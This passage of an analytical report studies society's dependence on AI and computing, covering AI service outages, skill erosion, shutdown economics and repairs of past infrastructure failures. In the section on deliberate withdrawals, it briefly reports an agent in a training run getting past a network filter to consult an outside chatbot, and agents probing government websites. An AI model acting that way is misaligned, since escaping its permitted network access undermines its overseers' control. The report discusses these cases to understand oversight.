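Outages are in one respect a cleaner test than a ban, because nobody announces them and they happen many times. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used them to study the stock market in "Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?" (2024). Trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and it fell more in shares of companies that had published news just before or during the outage, as one would expect if investors use ChatGPT to make sense of company news. Prices also moved less in the short run, which suggests that some of the missing trades would have come from investors acting on information.

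Some investors traded less for a few hours, but the exchanges kept matching orders as usual. The study is good evidence that people had made ChatGPT part of a task with real money at stake, but it can't show that they were unable to do the task without it. An investor who expects the service back by the afternoon may wait because reading a long report unaided isn't worth the effort.

In any study of a short outage, people may wait for the system to return. Their output then drops even though their skills are intact, so the study overstates how helpless they are. The study can also understate the danger, because an outage of a few hours ends before stocks run out or backlogs become unmanageable. Studying more outages of the same length would not correct either error.

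No comparable study seems to exist for the coding agents of 2026, which do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in 2023. The data for such a study is available, since GitHub records developers' activity to the second and the largest AI services all failed on the same September morning.

### The outage of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning in 2026. Outages of single AI services are common, but it is unusual for three to go down together, as Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Claude began returning errors at 6.23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI), failed at about 6.30. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, followed at 7.43.

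| Service | Trouble began | Service restored | What the company gave as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.23 a.m. | 9.16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6.30 a.m. | about 10.05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7.43 a.m. | Routing fixed at 8.17 a.m., later errors resolved by about 9.55 | A routing error |

OpenAI's times come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), and other outlets give slightly different ones. By these times, all three services had problems at the same time for between 34 and about 90 minutes. The companies mostly reported raised error rates rather than complete failure, so many requests still got through.

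The Memphis failure probably caused Claude's outage as well as Grok's. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in the spring to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis, and Claude failed within minutes of Grok. But Anthropic has not confirmed the connection, and it also runs Claude on capacity from Amazon, Google and others. Xinhua reported that public information did not establish a common cause.

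If Memphis was the cause, the competing products Grok and Claude shared a building, and a customer who paid for both as a precaution had less protection than the two contracts suggested. The coding tool Cursor, which offers models from several developers, ran into this problem. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor blamed its disruption on the trouble at Grok and Claude.

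OpenAI's failure is harder to connect to the others. ITPro reports a theory from users of the social network X that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can happen without extra traffic from other services. In an earlier incident that lasted about 40 minutes, OpenAI found that a change to its own settings had sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. Both explanations could be partly right, because extra traffic could expose a routing fault that would do little harm on a quiet day. OpenAI would have to show how many requests arrived that morning and where they went to settle the question.

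One unproven theory is that a failure at one AI company could spread to others that were working. If customers switch to competing services when theirs fails, those services need spare capacity to handle them, but AI companies have little reason to leave expensive chips idle.

People who used these services for work noticed quickly. Duke University's IT office first confirmed a fault at OpenAI, then reported problems with Claude, and declared both services working again by 1.04 p.m. Eastern time, according to the log in Duke OIT's *AI* (2026). The log mentions no emergency measures, and losing AI help for a morning is a nuisance for a university. Downdetector, a website where people report faults, received over 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most in more than a year.

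In the terms used for the water utility, restoration took less than four hours, and almost every customer's reserve time was longer than that. The stop was wide but very short. A longer one occurred on 23 July of the same year, when, according to OpenAI (2026), some users of ChatGPT and its other services had errors for almost seven hours after a supplier's network maintenance went wrong. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. The incident shows that, even without AI, a protective system can lengthen the restoration it is meant to support.

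### What counts of outages measure

The most quoted evidence that AI services are becoming less dependable comes from Ookla, which owns Downdetector. Ookla counted the days on which American users sent more than ten times the usual number of problem reports about a service. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

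Claude was counted as having a major disruption on 39 of 90 days, but that count depends on how many people use the service and report problems. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) explains that a service's usual number of reports is the median of its own daily reports. A day counts as a major disruption when reports exceed ten times that median, so a service with a median of 5 needs 51 reports, and one with a median of 2,000 needs more than 20,000. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. Because its customers multiplied, the same fault would have produced many more reports in 2026, and a median that includes the quiet months would make those days look exceptional.

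The figure also adds up services, so a day when both Claude and Gemini have problems counts as two. More importantly, it doesn't reflect how long each fault lasted. A day with twenty minutes of failed logins counts the same as a day with a ten-hour outage if enough people complain. NoCode.tech notes that the count does not measure uptime, the share of time in which a service works.

Part of the increase is probably real. Ookla blames rapid growth, failures at cloud providers and the more complicated tasks that people now give to AI agents. Luke Kehoe, who led the analysis, argues that a business using a hosted model takes on the risks of both the AI company and the cloud company underneath it. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people whose AI sometimes fails keep more of their skill, so frequent short outages may even do some good. A hospital or a bank would worry if the longest outages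 got longer, but Ookla's count can't show whether that is happening.

### Withdrawals on purpose

Deliberate withdrawals of AI systems have so far been less informative than one might expect, mainly because users had alternatives. They could be more informative than outages because a company or government can keep a system off for as long as it likes.

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, a few days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. Windsurf looked for capacity from other suppliers, offered its users a discount on a Google model and let them connect their own Claude accounts. This inconvenienced its customers, but nobody had to go back to programming by hand. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 also took away one model while other developers' models remained on sale. There seem to be no published figures on how many Fable 5 users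 switched models, waited or did the work themselves.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered more kinds of activity but involved customers less directly. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use lets a model browse websites or operate other software as well as write. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Both agencies described it as a pause in training, so it is weak evidence of how the public reacts when a service disappears. It shows that a leading developer was willing to give up some use of its best systems, with no fixed end date,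 when it no longer trusted its safeguards.

Users sometimes persuade a company to reverse a withdrawal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that they had lost a companion or a familiar way of working, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Those who complained had access to a newer and generally more capable model throughout, so their objection had little to do with lost skills. The case still suggests how much resistance a company may face if it withdraws a service that people can't replace.

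### The accounting firm

The clearest account of people losing a tool and then discovering that they lacked a skill is "The Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation" (2018), by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. An accounting firm had for years used ordinary business software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines, which a business keeps for a long time. The software calculated depreciation, the amount by which each asset loses value in the accounts every year. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants had to take this work back, and they found that they no longer understood it well enough to do it confidently.

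When relearning depreciation, it is harder to know which method applies and what to do when something unusual happens than to calculate a simple yearly charge. Suppose a machine costs £50,000. If its owner writes off the same amount each year for five years, the yearly charge is £10,000, and the machine's value in the accounts after two years is £30,000. If the owner instead writes off 25 per cent of the remaining value each year, the value after two years is £28,125. Selling the machine for £25,000 at that point produces a loss of £5,000 under the first method and £3,125 under the second. A program does these calculations in the background, so an accountant who has only typed in purchase dates may not know that there was a choice of method.

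The firm's staff recovered by doing the work themselves again and relearning the rules behind the calculations. This was feasible because accounting rules are written down in laws, standards and textbooks, so the staff could look up most of what they had forgotten. It also helped that accountants elsewhere still knew the rules, a spreadsheet could do the arithmetic, and the results could usually wait until the books closed at the end of a month or year. The same gap in understanding would be far more dangerous in a control room with a failing pump, because the operators would have only minutes or hours to fill it.

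In a later paper on such a firm, "The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion" (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained why nobody had noticed the loss earlier. As accountants came to rely on the software, they became complacent and paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own competence and checked its results less carefully. All three habits weakened their skill, which made them rely on the software even more. Managers were complacent too, because the accounts kept coming out on time. The accountants remained responsible for the figures, although some could no longer explain them to a client.

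This is the loop that Park and colleagues put into equations, observed in a real workplace, and an example of what Rohde calls capability masking. However, the study covered only one kind of firm and relied on what people said about their own work. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the study can't separate those who had forgotten the method from newer staff who had never learned it.

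Researchers often generalise from this case because there are so few others. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites it to support the claim that removing an AI system does not restore the human ability it replaced. He calls this loss *capability debris* and adds that workflows and performance targets also adapt to a system, so staff may still face targets set for work with AI after the AI has gone. This further problem is plausible, since an insurer that has come to expect fifteen clerks' work from ten people will find it hard to tell customers to wait.

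Frimpong's two examples don't test the claim about skill, and organisations that drop an AI system rarely have a reason to publish what skills their staff had lost. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants, then abandoned it because it had learned to prefer men. Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independent account of how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. The Dutch tax authority's system for detecting benefit fraud left an extensive public record, because officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and the scandal brought down a government. That record covers debt, broken families and slow compensation, but contains little about whether officials could still judge a claim without the system.

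### Why dependence makes people reluctant to switch off

These cases matter for safety as well as continuity, because someone may one day need to stop a dangerous AI system on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be sufficient. Even a switch that works perfectly can be too disruptive to use if people depend on the system.

Suppose a payments company suspects a defect in the AI that screens its transactions for fraud. If the defect is real, leaving the system on will cost £100 million. Switching it off for a week while engineers investigate costs £1 million, because the company has kept a team that can screen transactions with older methods. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance of a defect is above 1 per cent.

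Now suppose the company has dismissed that team, so a week without the AI costs £20 million in fraud and delayed payments. It should then switch off the AI only if the chance of a defect is above 20 per cent. If the suspected chance is between 1 and 20 per cent, a company that kept the team should stop and investigate, while one that dismissed it should carry on. The company without the team took on the real risk when it dismissed them, and probably recorded that decision as a saving.

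David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Italy acted early, while change was still easy. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that policymakers should weigh the economic cost before they ban a digital technology, but their revised results suggest that the ban's effect on programmers was too small to detect. A similar ban now would probably have a larger effect.

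The problem may be manageable, because an operator can often return to an earlier version, switch off only the risky functions or stop the system for some customers first, all of which are less disruptive than a complete shutdown. OpenAI's pause and the Italian ban show that people sometimes stop AI systems despite the disruption, but stopping those systems threatened nobody's life. If the system ran a power grid, the people in charge would have to weigh an uncertain danger from leaving it on against almost certain blackouts from turning it off, and they would be tempted to wait for more evidence.

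A working fallback reduces the disruption from a planned shutdown as much as from an accidental one, so a company that thinks only about outages underestimates how useful the fallback is.

### Rules for losing a supplier

Banks are the main businesses that already have to plan in detail for the loss of a technology supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy in case the supplier fails, its service deteriorates or the contract ends. The firm must document and test this strategy, identify alternatives, and plan how to move its data and operations to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service going during a transition period.

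British regulators ask for something similar, and they distinguish a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as when a supplier suddenly collapses. They also require banks to set an *impact tolerance* for each important service, meaning the most disruption customers and the financial system could bear. Since March 2025 banks have had to show they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. An impact tolerance expressed in hours is close to what this report calls reserve time, and the rule effectively requires restoration time to be shorter than that.

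These rules apply to an AI model that a bank buys as a service, but they help more with some kinds of stop than others. A transition period helps when a supplier withdraws in an orderly way, but not when its data centre has lost power. An exit plan that names a second AI company works only if that company is still running. On 3 September, a bank with Claude as its main model and Grok as its reserve would have lost both within minutes. Under the European rules, firms should consider long chains of subcontractors, and Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, gave ITPro the same advice after the outage. To do so, a bank has to know where its suppliers rent their chips, which the suppliers don't always disclose.

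Supervisors are watching the cloud companies more closely than the AI companies. In November 2025 the European authorities published their first list of technology suppliers important enough to supervise directly. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

The rules also do not specify who would do the work if every alternative supplier failed. A bank may satisfy its supervisor with a second model, an open-weight model on its own machines or an older program, and the European exit rules do not expressly require it to keep staff who can assess a loan or investigate a suspicious payment unaided. Hospitals and utilities in the European Union have less detailed obligations under the NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that requires continuity plans and some attention to suppliers' security but does not set out exit plans as the banking rules do.

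## How large computer and power failures were repaired

In several large failures of the past few years, restarting the systems was the hard part, although continuity plans usually assume that engineers can do this once they have found the fault. Servers failed again under the traffic that had built up, engineers lost the tools they needed for the repair, millions of machines each had to be fixed by hand, and some files had no backup. None of these failures affected AI alone, but AI services run on the same kinds of servers, networks and power supplies, so engineers restoring them would probably face the same problems.

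### Servers that failed again on restart

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for millions of people. The fault was in the networking gateway, a layer of servers between users and services such as Exchange Online, which handles email and calendars.

In July, Microsoft had changed the gateway's software to fix an earlier problem, but the change introduced a defect. Under certain loads, many tasks inside a server queued for the same locked resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they used older, weaker machines that were less susceptible to it. The new software then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

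Early on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States disrupted Teams, and its traffic moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online was using. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue, but later said in its final report that engineers had been installing a routine software update, according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft said the missing capacity would not have caused the outage by itself. About 15 hours after the Teams traffic moved, North American demand reached its daily peak and the servers began to lock up.

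Traffic management systems then steered users away from the failed servers, as they normally do, but the extra load triggered the same defect in the remaining servers. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the North American gateway servers were unresponsive. Traffic that North America could no longer handle moved to other regions and overloaded servers there too, because the barriers meant to contain the failure did not work.

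| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | Exchange Online starts to fail |
| 19:20 | Engineers work out that traffic has not grown and that many servers are missing |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other attempted repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers find that competing processes are blocking connections |
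| 07:20 | A repair reverses the July change on part of the capacity |
| 10:00 | Services begin to stabilise |
| 16:10 | The outage ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |

Engineers needed about eight hours, a third of the outage, to find what was blocking the connections. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old. The engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the old code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. They worked on large blocks of servers, in some cases more than half a region at a time.

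Restarted servers also kept failing under the traffic waiting for them, according to a statement by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, summarised in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. Partial repairs can therefore achieve nothing. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and users send 8,000 requests a second. With 14 servers out of service, the other 86 each handle about 93 requests a second. If 7 more fail, the remaining 79 each receive about 101, which is more than they can handle, and they start to fail as well.

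Now suppose 80 servers are down and engineers repair 20 of them. The 40 working servers receive 200 requests each and fail again. The engineers must either bring back 80 servers at once or turn some users away until enough servers are running. Turning users away on purpose is called *load shedding*, and Microsoft now plans to do more of it. In a real outage, the servers receive even more requests because people and programs keep retrying.

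Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to Microsoft's other gateway, so they came back earlier. Exchange Online could not, so it had no fallback.

Microsoft put its top engineers on the repair. Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* describes memos, which Reuters reviewed, in which the executive Amanda Silver wrote that the engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats. They struggled to keep one another informed of what they had tried, because the diagnostic data was scattered across several systems. More people might have made that worse, but the diagnosis, which took eight hours, would probably have taken longer with fewer people who knew the gateway. The engineers were also lucky that Teams, which they used to coordinate, could be moved to the other gateway.

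No published account describes a step in the repair that required AI, and Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was among the services affected. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose faults, and wants to resolve future incidents within an hour. Such agents might well have saved some of the eight hours. But if the agents relied on the gateway, its failure could also disable the agents meant to help repair it. Engineers used to working with agents might then take longer to repair it without them than the engineers did in 2026.

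### Hospitals without email

England's National Health Service fell back on "other IT systems or paper records", according to Arab News' *England's health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. A union leader warned of a massive backlog because emergency call handlers could not pass on patients' details in the usual way, though urgent call-outs seemed unaffected. Pharmacists had trouble reaching doctors' offices about prescriptions.

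The effects varied widely between hospitals. Whittaker reports in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* that Guy's and St Thomas' in London could not send or receive email but went ahead with its procedures, and that clinical systems in Leeds kept working. openDemocracy (2026) later wrote that almost all NHS trusts had lost email and some hospitals had cancelled operations, including caesareans. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) adds that the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, and that a hospital group in Toronto declared a "code grey", its signal for an infrastructure failure.

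None of these accounts reports a death. But the harm from a late cancer referral could take months to appear, and nobody seems to have published a count of cancelled operations. Most hospitals could manage a day without email because their records and equipment still worked, but a day without those would have been much more dangerous.

### Were layoffs or AI-written code to blame?

Many people suspected that Microsoft had caused the outage by replacing staff with AI. *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going* (Gongloff, 2026) reports that the company offered buyouts to 7 per cent of its staff in May 2026, cut 2 per cent in July, and offered buyouts to 27 per cent in October. AI was writing at least 30 per cent of the company's new code. Gongloff concedes that it is impossible to say whether the missing employees would have prevented or shortened the outage.

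He may also overstate the staff losses. He writes that the company had given up a third of its employees, but that figure includes people who were offered buyouts in October, many of whom may still have been at work in November. Only the earlier rounds could have affected how well Microsoft tested the July change.

The 30 per cent figure makes it quite possible that AI wrote some of the faulty code, but it isn't evidence about this change. Microsoft said within a day that the failure was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement that NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026) reprints, and its final report again ruled out AI tools. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it sells AI coding tools, and no independent investigator seems to have checked. The statement does not mention layoffs. To settle the matter, Microsoft would have to disclose who wrote and reviewed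 the July change, and whether people who knew the gateway well had since left.

The evidence so far fits a more ordinary explanation. The company tested the change on the wrong hardware, and Lamanna told colleagues that the component had "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", which began long before AI coding agents. Comprehension debt could explain the engineers' confusion during the repair, but Silver attributed the confusion to scattered data.

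### When the repair tools fail too

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook, someone issued a command to check the capacity of the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them. A program that checks such commands should have blocked it, but had a bug. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Engineers faced a circular dependency, because the outage had disabled many of the internal tools they normally used to fix outages.

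The disconnection then triggered an automatic safeguard. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, stop announcing their locations to the rest of the Internet if they can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one server has a bad connection, but that day all of them lost contact and stopped announcing their locations at the same time, even though they were still working.

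Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, explained the next day why the repair was slow. Engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely, because both the normal network and the emergency one were down. The loss of the name servers also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict security made it hard to get in and to alter the equipment. Janardhan thought the security was worth the slower recovery, since it protects the company every day and a failure like this is rare.

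The repair depended on a few people who understood the routers and had permission to physically work on them. Even a large number of other programmers could not have replaced them, and an AI assistant hosted in the same data centres would have been unreachable. If there had been fewer such people, or if all of them had been far from the sites, the outage would probably have lasted until somebody could be flown in. An AI company can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by keeping manuals, a telephone list, door keys and basic diagnostic programs somewhere that doesn't depend on its own network.

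### One small repair on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The software tried to read a twenty-first item from a list of twenty, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

Withdrawing the faulty update did not fix many of the affected computers, because they crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a limited repair mode, delete a file and restart it. Repairing an encrypted computer first required a 48-digit key, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed.

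Hospitals were hit harder than in the Microsoft 365 outage because many lost access to patients' charts. Bangkok Post's *Hospitals around the world hobbled by massive tech outage* reports that a hospital called off a Kentucky man's open-heart surgery on the morning of the operation. At one point, emergency operators in New Hampshire could see calls coming in but couldn't answer them.

For this kind of repair, the time needed is easy to estimate once the fix is known:

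days needed = machines × hours per machine ÷ (people × hours each works per day)

TechRadar's *Microsoft hits back at Delta* reports that Delta Air Lines apparently had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. To use invented figures, if each reset took 15 minutes, the job would take 10,000 hours of work. A team of 500 people working ten hours a day would finish in two days, and a team of 100 would need ten. Whatever the real figures, halving the number of people would double the time.

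The people repairing the computers did not need much skill. CrowdStrike's engineers found the fault, and ordinary support staff could follow the instructions or read them to an office worker over the telephone. A shortage of experts would have mattered less here than a shortage of people to carry out the repairs. AI could do little for a computer that crashed before it went online, although repeated restarts let some machines download the fix before they crashed again. CrowdStrike said about 97 per cent of the affected machines were back within six days.

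A service can remain disrupted after its computers are repaired. An airline, for example, must also know where its pilots are before it can fully recover. Delta cancelled more than 5,000 flights and recovered more slowly than its competitors. Microsoft's lawyer claimed that Delta had struggled most with its system for tracking and scheduling crews, which other companies serviced, and that it had turned down offers of free help. Delta replied that it had invested billions in its technology.

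### Files with no second copy

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It destroyed 96 computer systems, and officials shut down hundreds more to protect them from the heat. The public lost access to many services, including some used for identity checks and post office banking.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online store where about 125,000 civil servants kept working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup, which officials blamed on its size. Engineers could restore the other systems by repairing or replacing equipment and loading saved data, but without a backup, even more engineers could not have recovered G-Drive's files. Civil servants had to reconstruct what they could from their own computers, old emails, paper copies and a separate system that kept finished official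 documents.

Officials had trouble even counting the affected systems. They planned the repair from an incomplete list of 647 until they recovered the program that held the full inventory, and they raised the number to 709 about two weeks after the first count.

Government staff, contractors and equipment suppliers restored nearly all the systems in about seven weeks. There is no sign that they needed AI. With fewer specialists, the rebuilding would have been slower, and officials might have had to leave more of the minor services off for longer.

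South Korea lost many of those files permanently, but it could restore the functions they served because officials still knew how to do their jobs. Unlike a skill, a deleted file can't be recovered through practice. An AI company that lost every copy of a model's weights would likewise have to train the model again, at great expense, from whatever data and records survived. Even the largest open-weight models take up only about a thousandth of the space that G-Drive did, so their size is not a good reason to keep only one copy.

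### Restarting a power grid

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Voltages had risen too high, power stations had disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection raised voltages further. Operators then had to restart almost the whole system. Restarting a grid from a complete shutdown without outside electricity is called a *black start*.

It is difficult because most power stations need electricity before they can make any. A gas plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before its turbine turns. Hydropower is the usual starting point, since a small battery or diesel generator can supply enough power to open the gates, and falling water does the rest. The operators then work through roughly these steps:

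1. They open switches across the dead grid, so that the first power station does not have to supply everything at once.
2. They start a hydropower plant, or another plant that can start by itself.
3. They send its electricity along a chosen line to a larger power station, which uses it to start.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks, and raise output to match each one. The result is an island of working grid.
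5. They join the islands, after matching their voltage, frequency and timing.

The fourth step takes the most patience. A European grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply. With a common setting of a generator's automatic controls, the drop is:

fall in frequency = 0.05 × 50 × (added load ÷ generator's capacity)

Suppose a single 100-megawatt plant feeds an island. Connecting 10 megawatts of customers lowers the frequency by 0.25 hertz, which operators can correct. Connecting 40 megawatts lowers it from 50 hertz to 49, where automatic protection in Europe starts to cut customers off, and the initial dip would be even deeper. Operators also have to guess how much power each block of customers will draw, because after several hours without electricity, all the refrigerators in a neighbourhood switch on at once.

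Spain restored its grid with help from France and Morocco. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel that reconstructed the timeline. Operators re-energised a line from France 11 minutes after the collapse and the link from Morocco 20 minutes after that. They restored power outward from these borders while hydropower plants inside Spain restarted separate sections of the grid. Spanish reservoirs were unusually full that spring, which helped the recovery.

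Portugal shares a land border only with Spain, which had also lost power. It had two power stations under contract for black starts (restarting without power from the grid), one hydroelectric and one gas-fired. Their first attempts failed, but they succeeded at 4.11 and 5.26 p.m. Recovery sped up after 6.36 p.m., when a power line from Spain came back into service. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 12.22 a.m., after almost 12 hours, and Spain's at about 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours.

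In both countries, generators and batteries kept most critical functions running, but several people died, including a family in Galicia apparently poisoned by generator exhaust. Telephone networks failed in many places as their batteries ran down.

Operators in national and regional control rooms restored the power, together with power station staff and crews who could go to substations. They had to know which lines to switch on and in what order, sense when an island (a section of the grid running separately) was becoming unstable, and agree each step with colleagues elsewhere. ENTSO-E's account doesn't mention AI as a requirement. Machine-learning demand forecasts are of limited use when nearly all customers are disconnected.

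With fewer operators, the control rooms could have managed fewer islands at once, and the work would have taken longer. European rules require only 24 hours of backup power for the voice links between control rooms and for the substations that matter most for a restart. Spain needed about fifteen and a half hours. At half the speed it would have needed 31, longer than the backup power was required to last, and crews might have had to carry generators to the substations that were still dark. A moderate shortage of experts could therefore cause a disproportionately long delay.

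### Help from outside the failure

The people who repaired these systems all relied on something that was still working.

| Failure | What the repairers could still use | What they would have faced without it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Teams, on the second gateway | No usual way to coordinate the work |
| Facebook, 2021 | Roads, and other companies' telephones and networks | No quick way to reach the data centres or talk to the people there |
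| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Phones and unaffected computers to read the instructions on | Millions of broken machines and no easy way to spread the fix |
| South Korea, 2025 | Suppliers, other data centres and copies on people's own computers | Slower rebuilding and more lost files |
| Iberia, 2025 | Power from France and Morocco | A restart from internal plants alone |

Past repairs give little indication of how a failure would end if it also removed the help those repairs relied on. Even for failures of a familiar size, a short record of repairs is weak evidence. If n similar failures have all been repaired, the chance that the next one will not be could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 repaired outages, that limit is 1 per cent. For the five failures described here, the exact limit would be 45 per cent if they were similar, which they were not.

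There are no past cases of a month without any AI provider or of a black start across a whole continent. The failure of several AI services one morning in September 2026 doesn't count, since it ended within hours. The failures that were repaired don't prove that larger ones would be permanent. Engineers can learn from them what would need to survive a larger failure, such as independent communications, outside power and people who know the system, and can check for these in advance.

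### Practising for the failure

Before its October 2021 outage, Facebook had run exercises it calls "storms", in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline on purpose. During the outage, some data centres were drawing tens of megawatts less than usual, so turning everything back on at once could have caused a dangerous jump in electricity use as well as new crashes. Janardhan credited the storms with teaching engineers how to bring the load back gradually. But the company had never simulated losing the entire network between its data centres, so the drills had not prepared engineers for being locked out.

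Power companies can't black out a country to practise restoring its power. European rules require each plant that offers black start to prove at least once every three years that it can start without power from the grid, and operators rehearse the later steps on simulators. The failed first attempts in Portugal suggest that these tests and rehearsals miss some problems. In 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA ran a harder test on Plum Island, off the coast of New York State. Utility engineers had to restart a small, real grid that, in the scenario, had been without power for weeks, while a team of attackers tried to undo their work.

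Manual operation has also had one unplanned test. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to substations to close the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because they still had switches that a person could operate and crews who knew the substations. The companies then ran parts of their networks by hand for months while they rebuilt the control systems. Some American specialists who studied the attack doubted that more heavily automated utilities could have done the same.

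There seem to be no published results from a comparable drill in which a hospital, bank or utility switched off all its AI tools for several days. Such a drill could cover one ward or one shift at a time while the others kept using AI. Managers could record how long staff took to reach a steady pace, how fast the backlog grew and which tasks nobody could do.

The restoration time measured in a drill would still depend on the conditions. If managers announce the date, staff can prepare and the most experienced people will be on duty. A drill during a holiday week, without the two people who know the system best, would give a longer and probably more accurate estimate.

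## How long existing chips would last and what making new ones requires

After the fire in Daejeon, the South Korean government could buy new servers. That would not be possible if chip production ended everywhere. Reserve time would then depend on how fast existing chips failed, and restoration time would depend on how soon people could make new chips, even crude ones.

### A world with no new chips

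In May 2025 a Google researcher who posts as LaurieWired asked on X what would happen after "Zero Tape-out Day", when chip manufacturing stops permanently. (Tape-out is the step in which designers send a finished design to the factory.) In her timeline, as summarised by TechSpot, computer prices soar in the first year, cloud capacity stops growing and the most advanced chips start to wear out. Later, server processors are worth more than gold on the black market. After 30 years, computing resembles that of the 1970s or 1980s, the modern Internet is gone and people carry data on solid-state drives.

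The physics behind this is sound, since chips do wear out through electromigration and older chips with wider wires tend to resist it better. But the dates are guesses, and TechSpot gives no failure data to support them. The prediction that a Motorola 68000, a processor from 1979, could run for thousands of years applies at most to the chip, because the capacitors on the circuit board around it usually fail within decades. Writing data to solid-state drives wears them out too. The timeline also depends on nobody restarting even the simplest kind of chip production within 30 years, and the physics LaurieWired describes is no reason to expect that.

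### Electromigration

An electric current is a flow of electrons, and in a very thin wire they push some of the metal atoms along with them. Over the years a gap can open where atoms have left, which breaks the wire, or atoms can pile up and touch a neighbouring wire. James Black, an engineer at Motorola, published the standard formula for this in 1969:

MTTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(Eₐ/kT)

- MTTF is the typical time until a wire fails.
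- A is a constant that depends on the wire's material and shape.
- J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-section.
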